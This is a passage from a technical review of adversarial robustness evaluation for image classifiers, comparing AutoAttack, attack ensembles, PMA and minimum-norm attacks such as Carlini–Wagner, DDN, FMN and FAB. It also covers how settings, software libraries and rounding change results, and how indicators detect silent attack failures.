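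|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 12 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 1 / 3 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 / 0 / 1 | 12 / 1 / 0 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 4 / 8 |

For ℓ2, the ensemble was clearly stronger than AutoAttack on both measures. At the standard budget, accuracy under the ensemble was 1.5 points lower on average. For ℓ∞, the most widely used norm, AutoAttack was stronger at its own budget. The ensemble beat it on only one model, but never trailed by more than 0.9 points, and the average gap was 0.2 points. The greedy algorithm optimises the whole curve, which puts the ensemble at a disadvantage at any single budget.

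The whole-curve comparison also has a weakness, because AutoAttack doesn't return distances. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the ten accuracies with straight lines. Where the true curve drops steeply and then levels off, a straight line lies above it and lowers AutoAttack's score. Where the curve drops slowly and then steeply, the line lies below it and raises the score. The ℓ2 gap of 2.4 points is probably too large for this error to explain, but the ℓ∞ gap is only 0.3 points.

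The attacks also differ in how many queries they use. AutoAttack skips images that it has already broken, so its average number of queries depends on the model. At the standard ℓ2 budget, it ranged from 372 to 7,006 per image on the held-out models. The reported numbers imply that AutoAttack uses almost 10,000 queries on an image that none of its four attacks can break.

AutoAttack therefore needs fewer queries on weak models than on strong ones. On a CIFAR-10 model labelled C4, it used 6,983 queries per image under ℓ2 and left 70.9% accuracy, while the ensemble used 4,000 and left 70.2%. On an ImageNet model labelled I8, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 2.2% with only 372 queries. The ensemble used 4,000, more than ten times as many, to reach 2.0%, but it also returned the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

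The ensembles score about as well on the held-out models as on the training models, with a gap below 0.4 points for every norm and limit. But the two groups are not very different, since nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same paper or code library as a training model. I3, an ImageNet model with no such link, has the lowest held-out scores at 12,000 queries under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, though they are still high, between 98.3 and 99.1. The ensembles have not been tested on an entirely new kind of defence.

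### Does the choice of attacks change which model looks stronger?

Usually it doesn't, but models that are close together can change places. The table shows five CIFAR-10 models at the standard ℓ2 budget.

| Model | Norm used in training | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| C5 | ℓ2 | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| C18 | ℓ∞ | 59.3% | 58.6% |
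| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 58.9% |

C4 looks more robust than C5 under AutoAttack but less robust under the ensemble. The ensemble also ranks C5 above C19 and C9 above C18, reversing their order under AutoAttack. These are the only changes of order among the 20 CIFAR-10 models at this budget.

None of these differences is large enough to show which model is better in general. With 1,000 test images, C4's lead of 0.6 points under AutoAttack is six images, and C5's lead under the ensemble is three. If exactly one of the two models withstands the attack on 15% of the images, the standard error of the difference is √(0.15/1,000), or about 1.2 points. Another sample of 1,000 images could easily reverse either result.

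The drop in C4's accuracy isn't sampling error, because the ensemble and AutoAttack were run on the same images. The ensemble left eight fewer of them correctly classified than AutoAttack did, so AutoAttack must have missed an existing adversarial example for at least eight images.

The drops also vary with the norm used in training. For the four CIFAR-10 models trained only against ℓ2 attacks, accuracies under AutoAttack and the ensemble differ by at most 0.1 points. For those trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 accuracy is 0.1 to 1.5 points lower under the ensemble than under AutoAttack, except for one model that both reduce to zero. AutoAttack seems to slightly overestimate the robustness of models tested under a norm they weren't trained for. Testing more images won't remove this bias, and it can change the ranking of two models that are less than a point apart.

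The choice of budget affects rankings much more than the choice between these two ensembles. To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues also rank models by the area under the whole curve. They divide this area by the area for an imaginary best defence, which has, for each image, the largest distance that any of the models achieved. They call the result the Defense Optimality Index. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order of the models is the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

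The main exception is ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, where C15 ranks third at 4,000 queries and fourth at 8,000. The 4,000-query ensemble scored 91.1 on C15, its worst result on any model, so it overestimated C15's robustness more than any other model's.

### Rejecting a weaker model early

Scionis and colleagues illustrated early rejection under ℓ∞ with two models that differ widely in accuracy. At 8/255, the established model, C6, has an accuracy of 66.7% after 12,000 queries, and the candidate, C9, has 36.0% after 4,000. To close that gap, a better attack would have to fool C6 on nearly half of the images it still classifies correctly, without fooling C9 on any more.

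The rule is less safe when the models have similar robust accuracy. Suppose an analyst had measured C4 with AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budget and got 70.9%. After 4,000 queries with the ensemble, the candidate C5 is at 70.5%, so the analyst rejects it. But the full ensemble would have lowered C4 to 70.1%, below the candidate. The rule needs a reference attacked at least as thoroughly as the candidate. Even the same ensemble may work worse on one model than on another, and if the reference model's gradients are misleading, the rule will reject candidates that are better.

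### When one attack is nearly enough

For some models, combining attacks adds very little. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) developed a fixed-budget ℓ∞ attack called PMA (probability margin attack) in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. Its loss is the usual margin with probabilities in place of logits, which is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the true class. The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of targeted and untargeted cross-entropy. PMA takes 100 steps. In the single run they recommend, the first 25 steps only lower the probability of the true class, and the rest use the full loss.

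Xie and colleagues tested PMA on the ten leading CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, using all 10,000 test images, then added 16 other attacks one after another. On nine of the models, all 17 attacks together lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.28 points more than PMA alone. On the tenth, called Mixing, they lowered it by a further 1.36 points, from 68.43% to 67.07%. The paper's statement that the difference between 17 attacks and one is within 1% therefore fits the comparison with AutoAttack, where the largest gap was 0.99 points, but not the comparison with PMA.

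Adding more attacks also brought diminishing returns. Adding only a multi-targeted version of APGD to PMA achieved about 70% of the total reduction in accuracy on the nine models. This pair gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on every model tested and took a quarter of the time. FAB lowered Mixing's accuracy by 0.27 points when added directly to PMA, but it lowered no model's accuracy when added last, after 16 other attacks.

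Mixing ranks third of the ten models under PMA alone and under AutoAttack, but fifth under all 17 attacks. The next two models overtook it because the extra attacks lowered its result by 1.36 points and theirs by only 0.15 and 0.12. Nobody could have predicted this exception from the PMA result alone.

These tests also cast doubt on a result of Liu and colleagues. They reported that an AutoAE ensemble built specifically for the leading ℓ∞ model of the time reduced the model's accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under their general ensemble. Xie and colleagues later ran all 17 attacks on the same model, including most of the kinds in AutoAE's pool, and it still classified 66.52% of the images correctly. Dividing the steps differently among familiar attacks is unlikely to fool the model on another 20% of the images, so the 46.3% is probably a mistake.

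A small change in accuracy at one budget reflects only images whose distance is close to that budget, so it doesn't by itself prove that the distances are nearly right. It can still be roughly converted into a change in distance. The most robust of the ten models falls from 93.27% accuracy without an attack to 71.10% at 8/255 under PMA, an average of 2.8 points per 1/255. At that rate, the 0.10 points that the other 16 attacks gained correspond to a shift of about 0.04/255, or half a percent of the budget.

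That supports using one or two strong attacks for ℓ∞ tests of models with ℓ∞ adversarial training, as do the results of Scionis and colleagues. Tripling the queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the mean score on the held-out models by only 0.28 points under ℓ∞, compared with 1.12 points under ℓ1. The choice of attacks matters most when the test uses a different norm from the training. The ℓ∞-trained model I3 kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budget, but only 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble.

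## How much do settings and software versions change the result?

Two analysts who both run the Carlini–Wagner attack may get different distances for the same model because they use different penalty weights, learning rates, numbers of steps or software libraries. Some of the disagreement between attacks therefore comes from differences in configuration.

Pintor and colleagues provide figures that help to separate the two. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every image, with different settings or starting points, and summarised the results both by keeping the best run for each image and by using the single configuration that did best over all images. The table gives median ℓ2 distances on two networks that Madry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

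| Attack | CIFAR-10, best run per image | CIFAR-10, one configuration | MNIST, best run per image | MNIST, one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| BB | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.34 | 1.82 |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.71 | 2.01 |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.59 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 4.22 | 5.15 |

On CIFAR-10, the five attacks' medians are within 10% of each other when each attack uses its best run per image. When each uses one configuration for all images, the largest median is 30% above the smallest, and BB drops from second place to joint last. Most of the apparent difference between the algorithms on this network comes from how well one configuration suits all the images. On MNIST, the algorithm matters more. Even with the best of 16 runs per image, Carlini–Wagner's median is more than three times FMN's.

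FMN is less sensitive to its settings than most of the other attacks, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that it is robust to them. But on a certified MNIST network, its ℓ0 median rises from 5 changed pixels to 15 when all images share one configuration.

### Penalty weight, radius and number of steps

Carlini–Wagner is hard to shorten because its steps must cover both the search over penalty weights and the descent for each weight. In the DDN paper, Rony and colleagues compared three ways of dividing those steps. For the two short versions, they tried five learning rates and seven penalty weights on each dataset and kept the best pair. DDN used the same settings everywhere. The table gives median ℓ2 distances on undefended models.

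| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 1 weight × 100 steps | 1.64 | 0.162 | 0.959 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 4 weights × 25 steps | 1.74 | 0.154 | 1.338 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 weights × 10,000 steps | 1.41 | 0.145 | 0.398 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.45 | 0.133 | 0.323 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.43 | 0.132 | 0.319 |

On ImageNet, the shortest searches make the model look 2.4 to 3.4 times as robust as the full version of the same attack does. The full version took over 35 hours for 1,000 images, so analysts have a strong reason to shorten it.

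A fixed weight can also make the attack fail. For each MNIST image, Rony and colleagues ran targeted attacks towards all nine wrong classes. With one weight, the attack reached all nine on only 31.7% of the images. Searching over four weights, with only 25 steps for each, raised this to 69.9%, but the mean distance to the hardest class was 5.0, twice that of the full search. Adversarially trained models often need a higher weight than ordinary models.

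DDN has no penalty weight, but its radius factor γ involves a similar compromise. A smaller γ lets the attack settle closer to the boundary but takes longer to get there. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, DDN needs about 40 radius reductions at γ = 0.05 and would need about 400 at γ = 0.005. Rony and colleagues kept γ at 0.05 even for runs of 1,000 steps, where their own formula would allow about 0.005, so their results don't show how much a smaller γ would help.

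Pintor and colleagues varied DDN's initial radius and number of steps instead. Using one configuration for all images raised DDN's median by 3% on the CIFAR-10 network above and by 46%, from 0.79 to 1.15, on the certified MNIST network.

Ten times as many steps lowered DDN's medians by only about 1% in the table. Harder searches benefit more, and for the hardest of 100 random target classes on ImageNet, the mean distance fell 28%, from 1.71 to 1.22. The number of steps needed also varies greatly by model and norm. FMN took between 5 and 631 queries to come within 10% of its own result at 1,000 queries. That result may be far from the true minimum, so early convergence doesn't prove that the attack has done well.

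The suitable step size for FMN depends on the norm. The step size sets the ℓ2 length of each step, and a step of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 0.018. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 under ℓ∞, compared with 1, 5 and 10 under the other norms.

Some attacks are designed to avoid such choices by adapting as they run. In the ALMA paper, Rony and colleagues found the standard form of their method uncompetitive and made changes that included adapting the learning rate to the distance measure. But ALMA's AttackBench scores are uneven, so adaptation doesn't guarantee that the defaults suit every model.

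### Restarts

Croce and Hein tested FAB with 1, 10 and 100 runs per image. The table gives the remaining accuracy of two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ1, 5 | 78.3% | 39.4% | 17.6% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.5 | 47.0% | 20.6% | 12.2% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 91.2% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, 8.75 | 25.7% | 22.5% | 20.2% |
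| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 48.4% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 23.8% | 23.5% | 23.3% |

Restarts made a large difference on the MNIST network under norms it was not trained for, and almost none on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They also don't always make a weak attack strong. In the first row's test, PGD left 90.9% accuracy after one run and 88.2% after 100 runs, while a single run of FAB lowered accuracy further than 100 runs of PGD.

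### Tuning FMN automatically

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) chose FMN's settings separately for each model. They rewrote the attack with interchangeable parts, including three losses (the margin, cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio) and three optimisers (gradient descent, Adam and its variant AdaMax). Gradient descent can reduce its step size along a cosine curve, as in the original FMN, or whenever an image's loss stops improving. Adam and AdaMax have no separate schedule, so there are 12 configurations in total.

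Each configuration has numerical settings of its own, such as the learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Mura and colleagues tuned these by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. It works as follows:

1. Run the attack with eight settings spread across the allowed range, and record the median distance for each.
2. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that predicts the median for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
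3. Try the setting with the best prospect of improvement, which may be one with a low predicted median or one in a poorly explored region.
4. Add the result and repeat, up to 32 trials in all.

Mura and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained models under ℓ∞, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They tuned on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images or 1,000 ImageNet images and tested on 1,000 others from the same dataset. The next table gives accuracy at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (M1 to M9) and 4/255 for ImageNet (M10 to M12). For APGD, it gives the lower of the accuracies from two losses. "Ranked first" is the configuration with the smallest median during tuning, and the last column gives the best test result among the top three configurations.

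| Model | Default FMN | APGD | Tuned FMN, ranked first | Tuned FMN, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| M2 | 71.6% | 68.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| M3 | 70.4% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| M4 | 68.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| M5 | 67.9% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| M6 | 66.4% | 63.1% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| M7 | 67.2% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| M8 | 63.9% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
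| M9 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| M10 | 61.9% | 60.8% | 59.7% | – |
| M11 | 61.9% | 60.5% | 60.0% | – |
| M12 | 61.4% | 59.4% | 58.8% | – |

The first-ranked configuration lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points (2.6 on average) compared with default FMN. Not all of this gain comes from tuning, because the new version also takes steps suited to ℓ∞, whereas the default run used the original ℓ2-scaled steps with an initial size of 1.0. This initial size is a tenth of the smallest that Pintor and colleagues tried under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, so a better manual choice might have narrowed the gap on the CIFAR-10 models.

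Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN beats APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but this count uses the best of three configurations, which they could identify only from the test results. The first-ranked configuration beats APGD on four models, ties on one and loses on four, often by one or two images in 1,000. On ImageNet, it beats APGD on all three models.

On all nine CIFAR-10 models, the first-ranked configuration used the same loss, the difference of logits ratio. Gradient descent with this loss and the cosine schedule, which is close to the original FMN with the loss replaced, was always among the top three. Its best learning rate varied almost tenfold, from 0.031 to 0.299. On two of the three ImageNet models, the first-ranked configuration used the original margin loss. For one of these, the learning rate, momentum and dampening all ended at the top of their allowed ranges,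 so better settings may lie outside them.

The 32 trials took 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for one FMN run on the same number of images. The procedure implies that the 263 seconds cover one configuration, in which case all 12 would take about 53 minutes per model. With 128 images and 200 steps per trial, the 12 configurations would use nearly 20 million queries, compared with 400,000 for attacking 1,000 images for 200 steps.

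The speed comparison with APGD leaves out the time spent tuning FMN. On a batch of 128 images, tuned FMN took about 5 seconds and reached a median of 0.053, while APGD with a five-step search over budgets took 18 to 20 seconds and reached 0.054. At that rate, the time saved makes up for tuning one configuration after about 2,400 images, but making up for tuning all 12 would take more images than the CIFAR-10 test set contains. The two medians are effectively equal. APGD's search tried only whole multiples of 1/255, so its 0.054 corresponds to 14/255, and the smallest budget at which it would succeed could be anywhere between 13/255 (0.051) and 14/255.

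### The same attack in different libraries

Most analysts take their attacks from a software library, which has its own default settings. Cinà and colleagues ran every available version of each attack in AttackBench, so their results show how much the choice of library matters. The table compares the highest- and lowest-scoring versions under ℓ2 on two CIFAR-10 models, counting only versions that found an error on at least 99% of the images. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and AdvLib is the Adversarial Library.

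| Attack | Undefended model | Confidence-calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | AdvLib 96.0, TorchAttacks 65.3 | CleverHans 95.2, TorchAttacks 44.8 |
| FMN | original 97.6, Foolbox 66.2 | original 93.9, Foolbox 62.4 |
| PGD | ART 96.1, AdvLib 78.5 | Foolbox 87.3, AdvLib 75.9 |
| APGD | original 97.9, ART 95.8 | original 96.6, AdvLib 94.9 |
| FAB | AdvLib 96.9, original 96.8 | AdvLib 97.4, original 96.8 |

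On the undefended model, the best versions of these five attacks score within two points of each other, but two versions of Carlini–Wagner differ by 31 points, as do two versions of FMN. Someone who compared Foolbox's FMN with AdvLib's Carlini–Wagner would conclude that Carlini–Wagner is far better, but if they used the FMN designers' own code, they would find FMN slightly better.

The paper doesn't explain all these gaps. Foolbox's FMN matches the original under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ but does much worse under ℓ2, and its ℓ0 version crashes. TorchAttacks' Carlini–Wagner used only about a fifth of its 2,000 queries on the undefended model, which may explain part of its low score.

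The original implementation of APGD under ℓ1 scores 90.9 on average over the CIFAR-10 models, but ART's version scores only about 26. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to ART's default of starting the attack from five points instead of one. The extra runs at each budget use up the queries before the search can reach smaller budgets. So restarts, which helped FAB so much on MNIST, can make a result worse when the total number of queries is fixed.

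Restarts probably don't explain the whole difference. On the undefended model, ART's APGD scores 95.8 under ℓ2, only two points below the original. Under ℓ1, it scores 12, while the original scores 96. If ART's version lacks the original's special steps for ℓ1, that could explain much of the ℓ1 gap.

On ImageNet, the gap between AdvLib's APGD and the original code seems to come from the loss. AdvLib's version uses the difference of logits ratio and scores 95.9 under ℓ2 and 97 under ℓ∞, while the original ran with cross-entropy and scores 36.2 and 39.1. (One of the paper's tables nevertheless lists the two ℓ2 versions as giving similar results.) On CIFAR-10, the original scores higher by about two points under ℓ2 and one under ℓ∞, so those results are a poor guide to the ImageNet gap of about 60 points. Running one library's code with both losses would test whether the loss causes that gap.

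FAB's versions agree closely in the table, but two papers report very different results for it under ℓ1. Both tested an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks. In Croce and Hein's results, a single run left 49.3% accuracy at a budget of 10, so the median distance was just under 10. Pintor and colleagues, using another library's version, report a median distance of 225.7 for the best single configuration. With many runs per image, both papers report a median of about 3. The single-run gap is far too large to come from ordinary variation between test images, and neither paper explains it.

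### Rounding to pixel levels

Most attacks search over all pixel values between 0 and 1, but the published version of DDN rounds each value at every step to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. AdvLib has two versions of DDN, and AttackBench labels the second "DDN-NQ". The "NQ" most likely stands for "no quantization", or no rounding, though Cinà and colleagues don't define it.

| CIFAR-10 model | DDN, default | DDN-NQ |
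|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.3 | 98.0 |
| Certified | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 82.4 | 98.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 96.3 | 96.6 |

Rounding should matter most when the distances are small. If a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.1 is spread evenly over 3,072 values, each value changes by 0.0018, slightly less than half a level, so rounding restores every original value. At a size of 0.7, each value changes by about three levels, and rounding has little effect.

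The scores on the undefended and adversarially trained models fit this explanation, since undefended models typically have much smaller distances. The gap of almost 16 points on the confidence-calibrated model would fit too if that model also makes errors very close to many images, but the scores alone don't show whether it does.

Rounding alone changes the overall ranking. In AttackBench's ℓ2 table, DDN averages 92.9 without rounding, tied with APGD for first. The default AdvLib version uses rounding and averages 88.5, which would put DDN fifth.

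The default version may have scored lower because it solves a slightly different problem, not because it searches badly. Its result has to be an image that an ordinary file can store exactly. An unrounded adversarial example may stop fooling the model once someone saves it. AttackBench's per-sample minimum includes unrounded results, so an attack that rounds could find the closest storable image every time and still score below 100.

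### What makes a comparison fair?

Attacks given the same number of iterations can use different amounts of computation, because some need more passes through the model per iteration. Croce and Hein counted three passes for each FAB iteration and two for PGD, so they gave PGD 150 iterations for every 100 of FAB. But FAB needs a gradient for every wrong class, and they counted these as a single backward pass. On most CIFAR-10 models, AttackBench recorded about 360 forward and 1,620 backward passes for AdvLib's FAB. With two forward passes per iteration, that is nine backward passes per iteration, one for each wrong class, and 11 passes in total. By this count, PGD should have had 550 iterations for every 100 of FAB, instead of 150.

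Papers also define "query" differently. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes, so their 1,000 queries correspond to about 2,000 in AttackBench for an attack that also computes one gradient per step. Their count leaves out work that affects running time. On the CIFAR-10 network in the first table, they measured 84 milliseconds per ℓ2 query for FAB and 25 for FMN.

Tuning raises the same problem, since it uses queries that aren't counted in the final run, and it can also favour one attack over another. Rony and colleagues tuned the short Carlini–Wagner runs for each dataset but kept the settings of their own attack, DDN, fixed. Croce and Hein searched for good PGD step sizes but left the parameters of their own attack, FAB, almost unchanged. Both choices helped the competing attack, which makes the results in favour of DDN and FAB more convincing. Mura and colleagues instead tuned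 their own attack for each model and compared it with FMN at its default settings.

These concerns apply to comparisons between attacks. An analyst who only wants to measure a model's robustness can tune on the test images, because every misclassified image gives a valid upper bound, no matter how many settings the analyst tried.

Keeping the best setting for each image also takes a per-sample minimum, but over configurations of one algorithm rather than over different attacks. Pintor and colleagues' best-run figures are therefore results for an ensemble of 16 runs for Carlini–Wagner and 10 for DDN. Such an ensemble isn't always the best use of queries. On the CIFAR-10 network, the 16 Carlini–Wagner runs combined reached a median of 0.67, while a single DDN configuration reached 0.66, although finding that configuration took ten trials.

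## How can an attack fail without anyone noticing?

A model's accuracy at a given perturbation budget includes every image for which the attack finds no adversarial example within that budget, even if one exists. A minimum-norm attack that fails in this way returns a distance that is too large, or no distance at all.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested two image classifiers that both kept 48% accuracy under attack. Their checks found nothing wrong with the attack on the first, an adversarially trained network. The attack on the second, an ensemble of networks, copied its designers' own test and took only ten steps. With 100 steps, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 0%.

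### What to record when an attack finds nothing

If a minimum-norm attack finds no error on an image, the analyst still has to enter something for that image. Suppose an attack runs on six images, returns distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and fails on the sixth. The table shows the resulting summaries for five possible entries.

| Entry for the failed run | Mean | Median | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at 1.0 |
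|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40% | 0% |
| Infinity | infinite | 0.55 | 50% | 17% |
| Cap of 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 50% | 0% |
| Cap of 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 50% | 17% |
| Zero | 0.42 | 0.40 | 33% | 0% |

Recording a failed attack as infinity is safest, because every summary then remains an upper bound. Whatever the minimal adversarial distance of the sixth image is, the true median can't be above 0.55, and the true accuracy at 0.5 can't be above 50%. However, a single failure makes the mean useless, while the median remains usable until the attack fails on half of the images.

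If the failed image is left out, the reported mean is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true mean. For example, if the sixth image's true distance is 1.4 and the other five distances are exact, the true mean is 0.65, but the reported mean is 0.50. Substituting a cap for the missing distance guarantees an upper bound only if the cap is at least as large as the true distance.

AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example, as Pintor and colleagues point out. An analyst who measures the distance to the returned image without checking its class would mistakenly record the failed attack as a success at distance 0.

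An early version of Foolbox avoided this by filling the image with NaN ("not a number") after a failure. NaN can also cause errors, because comparisons such as "greater than" are always false for it. Code that counts the distances above 0.5 would find two of six and report 33% accuracy, as if the failure were a distance of zero. Subtracting the number of distances up to 0.5 from the total would give the correct 50%.

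Researchers can also replace a failure with a real adversarial example, such as the uniform grey image that Brendel and colleagues planned to use. The grey image is adversarial for every image whose true class differs from the class the model assigns to grey. No pixel value is more than 0.5 from grey, so the ℓ∞ distance is at most 0.5, and the ℓ2 distance for a CIFAR-10 image is at most 27.7. These distances are very large, but they are valid upper bounds, and checking the grey image takes one model query.

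### Six indicators of failure

A failed run that returns nothing is visible in the data. Pintor and colleagues designed six automatic checks that catch less obvious failures by examining how the search went. The checks are meant for attacks that lower a loss step by step within a fixed budget.

| Indicator | Fires when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient at the input is zero, or computing it causes an error | substitute a usable derivative for the faulty component |
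| Unstable predictions | the loss differs by at least 10% on average at random points very close to the input | average the loss over many random points |
| Silent success | the last point is classified correctly, but an earlier one fooled the model | return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | take more steps or larger ones |
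| Transfer failure | the result fools a stand-in model but not the real one | attack a stand-in that includes every part of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack finds no error even without a budget | change the loss |

Gradients can be unavailable because a component, such as JPEG compression, has no derivative, or because rounding turns a tiny gradient into zero. The usual remedy for a component with no derivative is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the real component in the forward pass and treats it in the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged.

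The check for unstable predictions compares the loss L₀ at the input with the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points nearby:

V = the average of |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀| over the 100 points, but at most 1.

The indicator fires when V reaches 0.1. In a test of nine models, the two with noisy predictions had average values of 0.41 and 1.00, and the other seven had at most 0.03, so the exact threshold hardly matters. The size of the neighbourhood is less clear, because the paper's text describes an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.001, but its pseudocode changes each pixel value separately by up to 0.0005. With the pseudocode's method, a typical random point is about 0.016 away from a CIFAR-10 image, 16 times the stated radius.

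Averaging the loss can take a lot of computation. For one defence, Pintor and colleagues averaged it over 2,000 random points. Each point needs one forward and one backward pass, so a single step takes 4,000 queries, twice what AttackBench allows for a whole attack.

Incomplete optimisation uses the best loss so far, L̂, which can only fall or stay the same. After n steps,

D = (L̂ ten steps before the end − L̂ at the end) / (highest L̂ − lowest L̂),

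and the indicator fires when D reaches 0.01. If the best loss starts at 5.0, stands at 1.2 after 90 steps and ends at 1.0 after 100, D is 0.2/4.0 = 0.05, so the attack needs more steps. In a run of only ten steps, D is always 1 if the loss fell at all. An attack with a zero gradient makes no progress, so this check treats it as finished. Only the check on gradients reveals why it stopped.

The analyst runs the checks in a fixed order, starting with tests for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten random images, because either problem would make a full run pointless. After repairing the attack and running it on all the images, the analyst checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, then repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of these checks explains why, the analyst runs it without a budget on ten images. If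 a problem affects one image in ten, a check on ten images would miss it about 35% of the time.

### Which indicators suit minimum-norm attacks?

The checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions carry over because they use only the model, the loss and the image. A zero gradient is especially harmful to FMN and FAB, which divide by its norm to estimate the distance to the boundary. With the margin loss, however, the formula for V can give false alarms. If an image starts with a margin of 0.01, a harmless change of 0.002 counts as 20% and triggers the indicator.

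Minimum-norm attacks are also particularly prone to transfer failure. They stop just past the boundary of the substitute model they attack, and the real model's boundary may lie slightly farther out.

Checking a minimum-norm attack for unconstrained attack failure takes no extra work. The attack has no perturbation budget, so every image on which it finds no error counts as such a failure. But an attack can find an error on every image and still return distances that are far too large, as one version of Carlini–Wagner did in AttackBench.

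The other two indicators need new definitions. In a fixed-budget attack, silent success means the attack found a misclassified point and discarded it. A minimum-norm attack can also return a misclassified point that is farther from the original input than one it found earlier, so the check should compare the returned distance with the smallest distance among the misclassified points it visited. The published designs of DDN and FMN keep the closest misclassified point, but a library's version may not.

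The check for incomplete optimisation suits minimum-norm attacks least. While DDN or FMN oscillates around the boundary, the best loss can stop improving even though the distance is still falling. A natural substitute for the loss is the best distance so far. Suppose an attack finds its first error at distance 1.6, and its best distance falls from 0.62 to 0.60 in the last ten steps. Then D, the drop over those steps divided by the total drop, is 0.02/1.0 = 0.02, which is above the threshold. A flat distance curve is only weak evidence that these attacks have converged, because their steps shrink over time and slow progress whether or not they are near the minimum.

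### What the indicators found

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to nine models, seven of them defences, using 100 test images for each. They first attacked the defences as the original papers had, then repaired each attack according to the indicators that had fired. They also ran APGD with two losses. The table gives each model's accuracy after each attack.

| Model | Original attack | Indicators that fired | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logits ratio | Repaired attack |
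|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | none | – | – | – |
| Adversarially trained | 48% | none | – | – | – |
| Defensive distillation | 95% | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 12% | 12% | 0% |
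| Diverse ensemble | 48% | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial example detector | 77% | incomplete optimisation, transfer failure, unconstrained failure | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | transfer failure | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Rejection class | 75% | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The undefended and adversarially trained models served as controls. A sound attack on them, PGD with 100 steps, triggered no indicator.

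Defensive distillation trains a network to be so confident that its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The repaired attack and the logits ratio loss both work directly on the logits. This explains why APGD fails completely with cross-entropy but succeeds completely with the logits ratio.

The diverse ensemble shows why the order of the checks matters. Its original attack took ten steps of 0.003, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.03. That is less than its budget of 0.031, so removing the budget could not help. The attack failed the unconstrained check because the run was too short, so changing the loss would have been the wrong remedy.

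The original attack on the JPEG compression defence was DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack. It targeted the network without the compression step, and 78% of its results did not transfer to the full model. The tested version also had an extra layer that makes gradients misleading. APGD crosses the boundary by a wider margin, but it still left at least 51% accuracy when it attacked the unprotected network. Accuracy fell to 1% only after Pintor and colleagues attacked the whole defence, using BPDA.

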